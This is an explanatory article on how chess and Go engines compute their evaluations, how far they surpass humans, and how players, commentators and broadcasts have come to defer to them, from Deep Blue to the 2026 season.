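# Human deference to superhuman chess and Go engines

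## What do chess and Go engines compute, and how far ahead are they?

Chess and Go are board games for two players, with no dice and no hidden information. An engine is a program that plays one of these games and analyses its positions. Engines passed the best humans at chess around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and at Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. People still play both games, but professionals now prepare with engines, broadcasters show engine verdicts beside the board, and amateurs check their games with an engine right after losing. Most people have come to defer to engines, meaning that they take the engine's verdict over their own without an independent reason to think it right. How sensible this is depends on what the verdict consists of and how much stronger the engine is than the person reading it.

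In chess, each side has sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to checkmate the enemy king, which means attacking it so that it cannot escape. By rough convention, a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Games between strong players often end in a draw. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a group that the opponent completely surrounds comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because Black starts, White receives compensation points (komi), which include a half point to prevent ties.

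### How an engine reaches a verdict

A chess engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Programmers call this method minimax. Suppose one move leaves White a pawn ahead after Black's best reply, while another wins a queen if Black blunders but loses a knight otherwise. The engine scores the second move as a knight down for White, because that is the result of Black's best reply.

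Chess has too many lines of play for an engine to search them all deeply. The starting position offers 20 moves, and later positions usually offer more. The FAQ for Stockfish, the free program that most chess players use, puts the practical limit of an exhaustive search at eight or perhaps ten half-moves, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish gets much deeper by skipping nearly all lines. It drops unpromising moves, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and follows forcing ones, such as checks, further than the rest. The FAQ measures the effect by the branching factor, which is the number of positions searched raised to the power 1/depth. At depth 50 that factor falls to about 1.5, which means searching roughly 640 million positions (1.5^50), and a home computer can do that. With 30 moves at every step, the count would have 74 digits. Because its search is selective, Stockfish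 occasionally misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found.

Engines also need a way to score positions. Older chess programs added up the value of the pieces and adjusted the total using hand-written rules. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* explains that this doesn't work in Go, because all stones have the same value and the lead depends on which groups survive and connect. Early Go programs therefore could not tell whether they were winning. In 2006 Rémi Coulom addressed this with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program finishes the game many times with quick random moves and records which first moves win most often. AlphaGo added two neural networks, models that learn from examples instead of hand-written rules. One learned to predict a human's next move by training on 30 million positions from strong players' games, which narrowed the search. The other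 learned to predict the winner from a position by training on AlphaGo's games against itself.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after three days of training it beat an older version 100–0. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It starts with the rules and a network that plays at random. The program plays itself, using search to improve on the network's suggested moves. Training then adjusts the network to better match the moves found by the search and the results of the games, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better player. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a volunteer project that follows this model in chess. KataGo, by the American programmer David Wu, follows it in Go. It became a standard training tool because it estimates the final margin in points as well as the chance of winning, as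 International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* notes.

Stockfish now also scores positions with a neural network, but a tiny one that takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Leela and KataGo use large networks that need a graphics card. KataGo considers 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Stockfish searches millions of positions in one second. The units do not match exactly, but the self-taught programs clearly evaluate far fewer positions than Stockfish and use much more computation on each.

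Humans may be furthest behind engines in judging positions. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, played against KataGo in July 2026. Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves better than the engine but could not tell which of two long sequences led to a nine-point win and which to a seven-point win. This is one teacher's impression of three games. If he is right, it matters for deference, because a player can check a sequence move by move but can hardly check a score estimate that comes without reasons.

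### What +1.5 and 62 per cent mean

Chess engines usually give their evaluation in pawns, with a plus sign when White stands better. An evaluation of +1.5 used to mean that White's advantage equalled a pawn and a half of extra material. In Stockfish, +1.00 now means an advantage with which the engine wins half its games against an equal copy of itself, at one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move. A forum thread, *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, gives the predicted results at +1.00 as 49.7% wins, 50.3% draws and no losses. At 0.00, nearly every game is a draw.

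From there the curve climbs steeply. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the developers' latest fit, and with its figures the probability W of a win at evaluation x is approximately

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2)).

For x = 1.5 this gives about 92%. The same log records a change of scale that raised a reading of +0.78 to +1.00, so +1.5 in September 2026 corresponds to about +1.2 in August. Scales differ more than that between engines. A Lichess blog article, *Understanding Chess Engines' Evaluations*, warns that +1 in Komodo almost never means the same as +1 in Stockfish.

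The 92% figure is a forecast for a game between two copies of Stockfish. Results between two people starting from the same position would be much less lopsided. When the score is near zero, though, it can understate one side's advantage in human play. The blog article shows a middlegame that Stockfish 14 scored at +0.3, nominally equal, from which White won 34% of games in practice and Black 16%.

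The same percentage can mean different things in Go and chess. In Go, a 62% win probability is an estimate that the side ahead would win 62 of 100 games from the current position if engines of KataGo's strength played both colours. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that in chess, AlphaZero, and Leela until July 2019, counted a draw as half a win, so 62% was an expected score. Over 100 games, it could mean 24 wins and 76 draws, or 62 wins and 38 losses, and the difference matters to a player deciding whether to take a risk. Later Leela networks predict wins, draws and losses separately.

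An engine's evaluation assumes strong play by both sides. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, describes this as perfect play, with no allowance for whether a human would find a decision hard, though "play as good as the engine's own" would be more exact. In his match against KataGo, Shin began each game with a two-stone head start, and the broadcast gave him a 99% chance of winning. Yet many Go experts had predicted that a single win in three games would count as a success, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. Both forecasts were reasonable, because the 99% assumed engine-level play and the experts were judging how a human would do. Morse estimates that professionals with the same handicap lose about 90% of their casual games against FineArt, another Go engine, despite starting from a "99%" position. Shin lost the opening game after his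 probability had passed 99%, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

### Tablebases: the part of chess with proof

All these numbers are estimates. Chess has proven results only for endgames with seven or fewer pieces, including kings. A database called a tablebase stores the true result of every such position.

Programmers build an endgame tablebase by working backwards from all the checkmates, which are losses for the side to move. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until it can label no more positions, and the rest are draws. The labels are exact results of perfect play by both sides, not a neural network's estimates.

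Stockfish can consult endgame tablebases while it searches. It reports 200.00 pawns when it enters a tablebase win and slightly less when the win is further away. For example, 199.50 means it can force its way into a tablebase win in 25 moves. Without the tablebases, it can misjudge a position. The Lichess article gives an ending that Stockfish 14 scored at +0.75 after searching to depth 44. That score usually means one side is much better, but the tablebase result is a draw.

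A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but proven results exist only for positions with few pieces left, near the end of the game. Full-size Go has nothing comparable, and Lantz doubts that any physically possible computation could solve it. For nearly all of both games, then, a player who defers to an engine is relying on an estimate, though one made by a much stronger player.

### The gap in rating points

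The standard one is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula for the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 200-point lead raises this to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. Jacobs puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history, peaked at 2882, which is 771 points lower. His expected score against Stockfish would therefore be 1/(1 + 10^(771/400)), or about 0.012 per game, which is roughly two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games. A strong club player rated 2111 would have the same expected score against Carlsen.

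The calculation assumes that both ratings lie on one scale, which is not quite true. A rating measures strength only relative to a pool of opponents. Adding 500 points to every engine on an engine list would not change any prediction for games between those engines. Only games between engines and humans could determine the offset between the two scales, and very few serious ones exist, because human tournaments ban engines and players gain little from a long series of losses.

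Draws distort the engine lists further. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that the rating formula converts into a gap of only about 60 points. Testers get more decisive games by starting from unbalanced openings, but this widens the rating differences by an amount that depends on the openings chosen. Some lists have put Stockfish above 4000. At 4000, Carlsen's expected score would be 0.16%, about a seventh of the earlier 1.2%. The FAQ concludes that rating Stockfish on a human scale has become almost impossible. The 1.2% therefore shows only the rough size of the gap.

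### The gap in pieces and stones

Humans and engines are rated in separate pools, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Handicap games avoid this problem because humans and engines play each other directly. The engine gives up material until the contest is even, and the amount it gives up measures how far ahead it is.

In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat the chess engine Komodo 5–1. Volunteers then began training Leela networks specifically to play a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the American grandmaster Awonder Liang, with an extra knight, won one game, drew seven and lost six. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 with an extra knight at blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the game. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds bots on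 his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) were among those who failed, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day.

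The engine Leela does better against humans in blitz than in slow chess. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against it with an extra knight, and he led 4–3 before the last game, according to a post in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The best evidence at slow speed comes from a Jerusalem club in November 2025, where players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and Leela replied at blitz pace. Over 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) estimates from these results that Leela would break even in slow chess against an international master rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

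The estimates are rough because most of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, and only two of the games tested plain knight odds. The odds bots also differ from the engine people use for analysis. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that they deliberately depart from the best move to exploit human mistakes. Their results measure how difficult a specialised program can make the game for a person, which is different from the Elo gap.

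In Go, the handicap consists of stones that Black places before White's first move. Two stones are worth about 18 points. With two stones, Shin lost his first game to KataGo in July 2026 and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The conditions helped him. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse adds that the organisers had toned down settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Before the match, Shin told reporters in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* that at first he could not win any practice games with two stones. After the match, he still would not claim that he could win consistently with that handicap. He later said in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이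 답이다* (2026) that beating an engine on even terms would be impossible even if all humanity made it the goal.

The best human player alive, then, needs a handicap of about two stones, even after months of preparation and against a restricted engine. Other professionals need more, but nobody knows how much more. In April 2026 a different Go AI gave unnamed professionals between three and six stones, and xela (2026) collected the results in *Code Name*: the humans lost the one game at three stones (on time), won the one at four, won one of three at five and won both at six. Seven quick games with such inconsistent results don't establish how many stones professionals need. Contributors to the same thread recall that professionals before AlphaGo said they would beat God with three or four stones, a guess that has held up better than most from the period.

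### Three kinds of deference

Against an opponent this strong, some deference is plainly reasonable. But the word covers three acts, and they do not stand or fall together.

Following the move means playing the engine's first choice. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls doing this uncritically "hitting spacebar", after the key that enters that move. Jacobs relays a warning that a player can lose without understanding why once the opponent leaves the memorised line.

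Accepting an engine's verdict means believing its evaluation of who is ahead. Shin says one benefit of AI is that Go, once hard to follow, now has something like a football or baseball score to show who is ahead. A player can accept the verdict without playing the move the engine recommends. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa played a reply that engines had long rated as inferior. His opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. Jacobs describes this as a deliberate style among younger grandmasters, who know which move the engine ranks highest and choose another that a human will find awkward to face.

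Judging players by an engine means comparing their moves with its choices and drawing conclusions about their skill, nerve or honesty. Kaufman did a mild form of this in Jerusalem. He looked up each player's accuracy on Lichess, a percentage rating of how well their moves hold up against Stockfish's analysis, and found that nobody had beaten the rookless Leela with less than 97%, while some had lost with 90 to 92%. The engine's assumption of strong play is most misleading in these judgments, because an evaluation falls by the same amount whether the missed reply was obvious or one that no human would have found in the time. According to its FAQ, Stockfish supplies only evaluations and a best move, and labels such as "blunder" and "brilliant" come from the websites and interfaces built on top.

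## How did chess players come to trust engines over themselves?

Before Garry Kasparov first played a match against IBM's Deep Blue, in February 1996, most experts expected him to win. The American grandmaster Michael Rohde said that computers could see all the possibilities but had great difficulty judging whether one position was slightly better than another. "And that's where humans still have a big edge," he said (NPR, *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago*, 2026). Kasparov won the match 4–2. About fifteen years later, no human could compete with the best engines, and players were using them to compare positions that differed only slightly, which Rohde had considered a human strength.

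### The draw that Kasparov resigned

Kasparov won the first game of his rematch with Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. In the second game, Deep Blue had White and outplayed him throughout. On move 45 it attacked his queen with a rook. Kasparov resigned because, as The Spectator (1997) explains, trading queens looked forced and would have lost him at least a piece a few moves later.

Some hours later, analysts found that Kasparov could have drawn. In the line given by Hartston (1997) in *Chess*, Black moves the queen deep into White's half of the board, lets White take a bishop for nothing, and then makes a quiet rook move. White is now a bishop ahead and has a free move, but cannot stop the black queen from checking the king repeatedly, so the game is a draw by perpetual check. One computer found a pawn move that seemed to refute the idea, but further analysis found an answer. A participant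 in the forum thread *Deep Blue* recalls that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince everyone else. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), Kasparov's team told him about the draw at lunch the next day, after a glass of wine, and he thought for five minutes before he accepted it.

Most of the evidence supports the verdict that the position was a draw, but nobody has proved it, because the twenty pieces on the board are far too many for a tablebase. In the thread *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) checked the position with a later engine. Its evaluation dropped from about +2 to +0.40 within a second, and its main line was a series of queen checks. In another thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one user reports that Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* calls the position lost after all, and another replies that the queen move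 draws despite a large initial score.

Deep Blue missed the saving move too. According to its log, which Silver reproduces, it evaluated the final move at +1.62 and predicted that Kasparov would trade queens. Two days later, during game 3, C.J. Tan of the IBM team announced on stage that they had given Deep Blue the saving move and that after several minutes it had evaluated the position as a draw. The audience thus learned from the computer's own analysis that it had not deserved its win. Hartston called this announcement the "definitive pronouncement".

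Kasparov's comments after game 3 suggest that he credited Deep Blue with too much. In game 2, the program had passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet bishop move that cut off his counterplay. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan later called it "an incredibly refined move", as ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* reports. Kasparov said that only the world's top players could find such a move, and that he could not understand how the same machine had then missed an "easy" draw. He suggested that humans had been choosing moves for it. His resignation in game 2 is weaker evidence. He may have assumed that the machine could not have left him a way out, but Schaeffer and Plaat give the simpler explanation that he expected to lose and did not want to drag out the humiliation.

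His argument assumes that a player who finds a very hard move will not miss an easier one. That is a fair assumption about grandmasters, but it was wrong about Deep Blue. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the program spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three, because the score of its first choice fell as it searched deeper. The same search procedure found the bishop move, because the reasons for it lay within the depth the program could search, and missed the perpetual check, which lay a few half-moves deeper.

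The Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, came to doubt that Deep Blue had been so strong. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), he describes going through the 1997 games on a laptop with the commercial program Fritz while preparing for his own match. When a move depended on calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and when it depended on judgement, Fritz usually chose a slightly better one. Kramnik could not understand how Kasparov had lost. MIT Technology Review's *What the history of AI tells us about its future* (2022) quotes Kasparov's later remark that the machine, at its best, "played like a god". Kasparov also wrote that game 2, which he resigned although he had nothing to lose by playing on, had left a scar and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. He drew the next three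 games and lost the last.

### Playing to the engine's weaknesses

Kasparov had deliberately chosen a slow, closed position in game 2. In a closed position, the two sides' pawns block each other, and the pieces manoeuvre behind them until one player can break through. Such plans can take twenty moves to pay off, too far ahead for a program that searches twelve half-moves (six moves by each side). Programs are better suited to open positions, where there are more captures and checks to calculate.

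By the 1990s, chess programs' weaknesses were common knowledge. Keene's *Deep end* says that Kasparov studied the games of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, before he beat it in 1989, and noticed that it handled slow squeezes and unfamiliar openings badly. When he lost the first game of the 1996 match against Deep Blue, The Independent's *Chess* criticised him for ignoring what "everyone knows", that he should keep the position closed and avoid complications. Müller and Schaeffer list other weaknesses that players targeted. Programs of the period rarely rated any positional advantage as worth a pawn, and they did not account for a trapped piece staying trapped. In quiet positions, they often made weakening moves because they had nothing to attack.

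Against computers, David Bronstein, who had played for the world title in 1951, would give up a pawn, let the program evaluate its position as better, and then attack its king. He scored 11½ out of 12 at the 1992 and 1993 Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where humans played only computers. In one of those games, the program Hitech counted the material as level although one of its rooks was trapped.

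The advantage still shrank. In the Harvard Cup, where American grandmasters played programs with 25 minutes a side, the humans scored 84% of the points in 1989, 72% in 1992 and 65% in 1995. These figures understate the programs' progress because the strongest ones did not compete after the first year. At Aegon, the computers outscored the humans for the first time in 1993 and again every year from 1995 to 1997, though Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups varied too much for a fair comparison.

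Players who targeted the machine's weaknesses also gave up some of their own strengths. Kasparov began game 3 of the 1997 match by moving his queen's pawn one square to get Deep Blue out of its stored moves, and he drew. In game 6 he played a defence he rarely used against humans, made a well-known mistake on move seven and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves, and that he "was asking for trouble" by choosing openings he hardly knew.

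In 2002 Kramnik won two of his first four games against Deep Fritz and drew the others, then blundered a piece, lost the next game after a sacrifice, and drew the match 4–4. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with the program Deep Junior. On move ten of the fifth game, it sacrificed a bishop to attack his king. *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3*, a report by the international chess federation (FIDE), says that he did not want to risk analysing the sacrifice at the board and quickly forced a draw by repetition. Against a human he might have tried to show that the sacrifice was unsound, but here that meant competing with a computer at calculation. His decision was sensible, but it was also deference, because he did not test the machine's move.

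In November 2005, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao, which is usually cited as the last human win against a leading engine in a slow tournament game. A year later Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn. In one game he overlooked a checkmate in one move. That mistake shows little about whether he or the engine judged positions better, but to win the match he also had to avoid such lapses for six games against an opponent that never had them. Kramnik thought it was still just possible to beat a top program in 2006, but by about 2010 he saw no chance.

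Anti-engine play still worked when the engine gave a handicap. In 2015 Neuman, a player rated 2468, won three straight games against the engine Komodo by building a solid pawn structure and exchanging pieces. When Komodo then gave him only a pawn and the first move, he lost in 34 moves, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*.

### From blunder-checker to referee

Professionals began using engines before the engines were stronger than they were. Kramnik first saw their usefulness in 1995, when he helped Kasparov prepare for a title match against Viswanathan Anand. The players analysed on a board and ran the computer in the background to catch simple oversights. Although the computer was weak, it regularly embarrassed them. In 1994, the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who was also working on a chess program, had predicted that once computers could analyse properly,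 nobody would publish analysis without consulting one.

A newer engine later corrected a grandmaster's analysis of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue. In 1998 the British grandmaster John Nunn, using the best software he had, concluded that Kasparov had missed a win in game 4. In the second part of *Komodo 8* (2014), Silver gave the position to the Komodo 8 engine, which found a defence and evaluated the position as exactly equal. Deep Blue's log contained the same defence. Nunn had also criticised Deep Blue for drifting in that game and called one of its pawn moves "very ugly". Komodo chose that move too, though it rejected another pawn advance two moves later. ChessBase, which published the comparison, was selling Komodo 8 at the time, but anyone with an engine could check the moves.

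Amateurs went through a similar change. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* describes the argument after the game as the best part of a tournament in the 1990s and 2000s, when players and bystanders would dispute what should have happened. At its author's first tournament in a long while, his opponent typed their moves into an engine while they queued for a sandwich. The draw they had both been proud of turned into a list of blunders, which left them nothing to argue about. In *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, Markoš (2026), who played for Slovakia for many years, makes the same observation about strong players. He writes that in 2026 chess players hardly look for answers themselves any more.

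Chess programs of the 1990s did not sacrifice a pawn for a positional advantage. That was the last of the old weaknesses, and it disappeared with AlphaZero. DeepMind said AlphaZero would sacrifice material early for long-term gains, according to PYMNTS's *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026). Players who admired this style could now learn it from a machine. They often credit AlphaZero's published games with encouraging them to push the pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king early. AlphaZero's influence on human play is hard to separate from that of other engines. El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026) lists it among the engines that grandmasters train with, but DeepMind never released the program, so players can run its imitator, Leela, instead.

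### How a professional prepares an opening

Tournaments ban engines during play, so professionals use them beforehand, mostly to prepare openings. A player searches a database of the opponent's games for openings the opponent relies on and branches the opponent has not faced for years. The player then sets up a position from one of these branches. Hindustan Times' *From X3D Fritz to AlphaZero, what makes chess engines tick?* notes that this position may be as late as move 20 or 25, because the earlier moves are already familiar. The engine lists its best moves with an evaluation for each, and the player picks one and saves it.

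Next the player enters replies the opponent might make, including some the engine ranks low, and runs the engine again after each one. Repeating this produces a branching collection of moves and evaluations, which players call a file. If a player wants an answer to two replies at each of ten turns, the file needs 1,024 lines (2^10). With three replies at each turn, it needs 59,049. No one can memorise all of that, so the player has to judge which replies are likely.

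Players can skip this judgement by what Gustafsson calls "hitting spacebar", which means pressing the key repeatedly to get the engine's best move for White, then its best move for Black, and so on. This produces one long, nearly perfect line, but it doesn't show how to answer the second-best reply, which a human opponent may well choose, or explain why any of the moves are good. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) counts both understanding and memorising the moves in the file as part of the work.

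When both players have prepared well, the opening gives neither much of an advantage. According to Jacobs, masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, along lines that both know to be equal. The 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana became the standard example. They drew all twelve slow games, over more than 50 hours, and Carlsen kept the title in faster tiebreak games. Many people took this as proof that perfect preparation had killed slow chess.

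Twelve draws in a row are weaker evidence than they look. If evenly matched players draw 80% of their games, and each result is independent, they will draw twelve in a row about 7% of the time (0.8^12). At 90%, the figure is 28%. The match does suggest that draws were very common at that level, but it doesn't show how many came from memorised openings and how many from strong defence later in the game. Players also had ways to secure draws before engines were any good. Kramnik took the title from Kasparov in 2000 with the help of the Berlin Defence, an opening that had gone out of fashion, and drew all four games in which he used it.

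### Second-best on purpose

Peter Doggers, who wrote *The Chess Revolution*, told Bloomberg that players had stopped trying to get a clear advantage from the opening and now try to surprise their opponents. Jacobs, who quotes him, gives two examples from the 2024 Candidates Tournament. Hikaru Nakamura drew after choosing a little-studied branch considered weaker in opening theory. Praggnanandhaa was bolder and won with a move that engines rate as inferior.

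Praggnanandhaa had Black against Vidit Gujrathi in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most heavily analysed openings. On his fourth move, when Black normally develops a knight, he pushed the pawn in front of his king's bishop two squares. The push attacks White's centre but also weakens the cover around Black's own king. Peter Leko, a commentator and former challenger for the world title, said he had not seen the move in 25 years and was "speechless". Praggnanandhaa could study the resulting positions at home, while Gujrathi had to work them out at the board with his clock running.

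The choice makes sense because the move gives up little compared with a human mistake. If a surprise concedes 0.3 pawns, the formula given earlier for Stockfish's current scale implies that an engine with that advantage would win only about 3% of games against a copy of itself. People make decisive errors far more often, and half of the human games from the +0.3 middlegame described earlier ended with a winner. A small concession can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the opponent's next ten decisions harder. The player also has less to prepare, because one surprise is enough, while the opponent would need an answer ready for every such move.

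Players who knowingly reject the engine's first choice in this way decide for themselves which move to play, but they still defer to the engine about how good the position is. They have to judge which positions a particular opponent has neglected or will find unpleasant, because an evaluation does not show that. They then use the engine to find out how much a surprise concedes, and drop the idea if it concedes too much. The surprise also loses its value quickly, because the next opponent can look up the refutation with an engine the same evening. Real disagreement would mean playing a line that the engine rated as losing in the belief that the engine was wrong, and neither Praggnanandhaa nor Nakamura did that.

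Machines may come to handle even the human part of the judgement. The neural network Maia predicts the move a player of a given strength is likely to play, rather than the best move. According to The New Indian Express' *Chess World Championship* (2026), Gujrathi began building a similar predictor in June 2026, and FIDE used it in its broadcast of that year's world championship to put a percentage on each player's likely next move. He made it for spectators, but its forecasts would also help a player choose how to surprise an opponent.

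### Shuffled starts and the 2026 season

Carlsen responded to engine preparation by changing the starting position. In freestyle chess, also called Chess960, organisers shuffle the pieces on the back row before each game, keeping the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. This allows 960 starting positions, and opening preparation for the normal one is nearly useless in the other 959.

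Carlsen gave up the classical title after his 2021 defence, citing a lack of motivation, and focused on freestyle and faster games. In February 2026 he won FIDE's first freestyle world championship, beating Caruana 2½–1½ in the final after winning a game from a completely lost position, as El Periódico reports. Freestyle shuffles the starting position, so players can't rely on memorised moves. They still trust engines as much, because engines analyse shuffled positions just as easily and players can consult one as soon as the game is over. FIDE has also begun adding titles in other formats that Carlsen supports. Hindustan Times' *Chess has a world champion problem* (2026) quotes Ian Nepomniachtchi, who twice played for the classical title, as saying that no other title compares with the classical one.

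The classical championship took place in Geneva in late 2026 between two 20-year-olds, Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Sindarov had qualified by winning the Candidates with six wins and no losses, and one highlight was a sideline that caught Caruana unprepared, according to Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026). Unusually for his generation, Gukesh was kept away from engines by his trainers until his rating passed 2500, about grandmaster level, and he became the youngest world champion at 18. One player's success isn't enough to recommend the method, particularly as he came to Geneva ranked 26th in the world after a very poor year.

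The first game began with the Berlin Defence, 26 years after Kramnik revived it. Sindarov chose a slightly unusual rook check on move nine, and the players drew after 38 moves. In the second, Gukesh played the London System, once a club player's opening. At a training camp in 2015, Carlsen and Kramnik had judged it good enough for top-level play. Defector's account of the match describes the opening battle as a search for a surprise as much as for the objectively best move. Markoš had expected a cautious, balanced contest, and the first four games were drawn. Then Gukesh miscalculated in an endgame and lost game 5. Sindarov also won game 6 and led by two wins after seven games.

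## How did live evaluations change commentary and the judging of players?

The broadcast of the 2000 world championship match showed one player's clock and nothing about the state of the match. By 2023, viewers of the championship saw both clocks, the match score, a second board on which commentators tried out moves, and an evaluation bar. The bar is a black-and-white column beside the board, and its white part grows as the engine's evaluation moves in White's favour. Eckl compares the two broadcasts in *Engaging fans in "boring" sports* and writes that all major chess broadcasts now include a bar.

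Before the evaluation bar, commentators had to work out for themselves who stood better, and sometimes they couldn't. In *Chess Broadcasts on the Internet*, the chess historian Edward Winter (2015) praised the best hosts for saying so when they did not know. He contrasted them with spectators at home who had "full computer support" and posted scornful comments all day. The bar gives every viewer the evaluation those spectators already had, so commentators now mostly explain a verdict the audience can already see. When a commentator suggests a move and the bar drops, they are tempted to take the move back and move on. If they do, viewers never learn what was wrong with it.

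### The dispute over the bar

The argument peaked in April 2024, during the Candidates Tournament. ChessDojo (2024), a training channel that streams without an engine, spent almost an hour of one episode on it. The guest, Norwegian grandmaster and commentator Jon Ludvig Hammer, thought engine-free streams suited a niche audience but wanted the big broadcasts to keep engine assistance. The case for the evaluation bar is that most viewers cannot judge a position. Eckl shows two positions from one of his own games and asks the reader who is winning. With the bar added, a newcomer may still not understand what happened between the two positions but can tell who is winning.

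Critics reply that the bar hides how hard a move is to find and ends discussion too early. A viewer in *The evaluation bar in the Speed Chess Championship streams* cites a daring knight capture by Ding Liren, the Chinese grandmaster who later became world champion. The bar hardly moved, so the audience knew at once that the idea achieved nothing and had no reason to puzzle over it. In American Chess Magazine (2025), the Lithuanian grandmaster Šarūnas Šulskis defends a young player who castled queenside against Vidit Gujrathi. Commentators had preferred castling kingside while "conveniently wielding an evaluation bar in the comfort of their study". Without disputing the engine's evaluation, Šulskis explains that the player had been planning to castle queenside for ten moves.

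In *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, Say Chess thinks the bar was only part of the complaint. Chess.com's broadcast of the 2024 Candidates borrowed the pace of American sports television, with advertising breaks and excitement built around swings in the bar. On chess24's broadcast of the 2018 event, the grandmasters Jan Gustafsson and Peter Svidler had analysed at about the speed of the games. Chess.com and chess24 had since merged, leaving viewers with one fewer large broadcast. Comparing the two broadcasts can't isolate the effect of the bar, because the pace, hosts and advertising changed too. In 2026 FIDE hired Svidler and Gustafsson for its own Candidates broadcast.

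Commentators can still give their own assessments when an evaluation bar is on screen. During the 2021 title match, grandmasters on the official broadcast could see the engine's evaluation but spent much of the time discussing their own. One compromise would be to show the bar for the position on the board and switch it off for the variations commentators try out. Viewers would still see the score of the game, and commentators would have to work out for themselves why an idea fails.

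### Grischuk's blunder

In September 2019 the Russian grandmaster Alexander Grischuk played Ding in the fifth round of the World Cup. On move 14 Grischuk attacked a pawn with his queen. The engine recommended a bishop move in reply and scored the resulting position at −2.91 at depth 41, roughly as if White had lost a piece. Spectators online called the queen move a huge blunder, and some concluded that top players were not as good as their ratings suggested.

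Shah (2019), an international master and co-founder of ChessBase India, went through the winning line, which begins with a bishop move. White has to give up a rook for the bishop. Black then needs two precise queen moves and a knight sacrifice. When White takes the knight, Black can capture a knight in return, but White can then force a draw with a pawn push. The winning move is a quiet rook move, fourteen half-moves after the bishop move. Ding, who was rated 2811, thought for nearly seven minutes and offered a rook for a knight instead of playing the bishop move. He reached a roughly equal position and drew.

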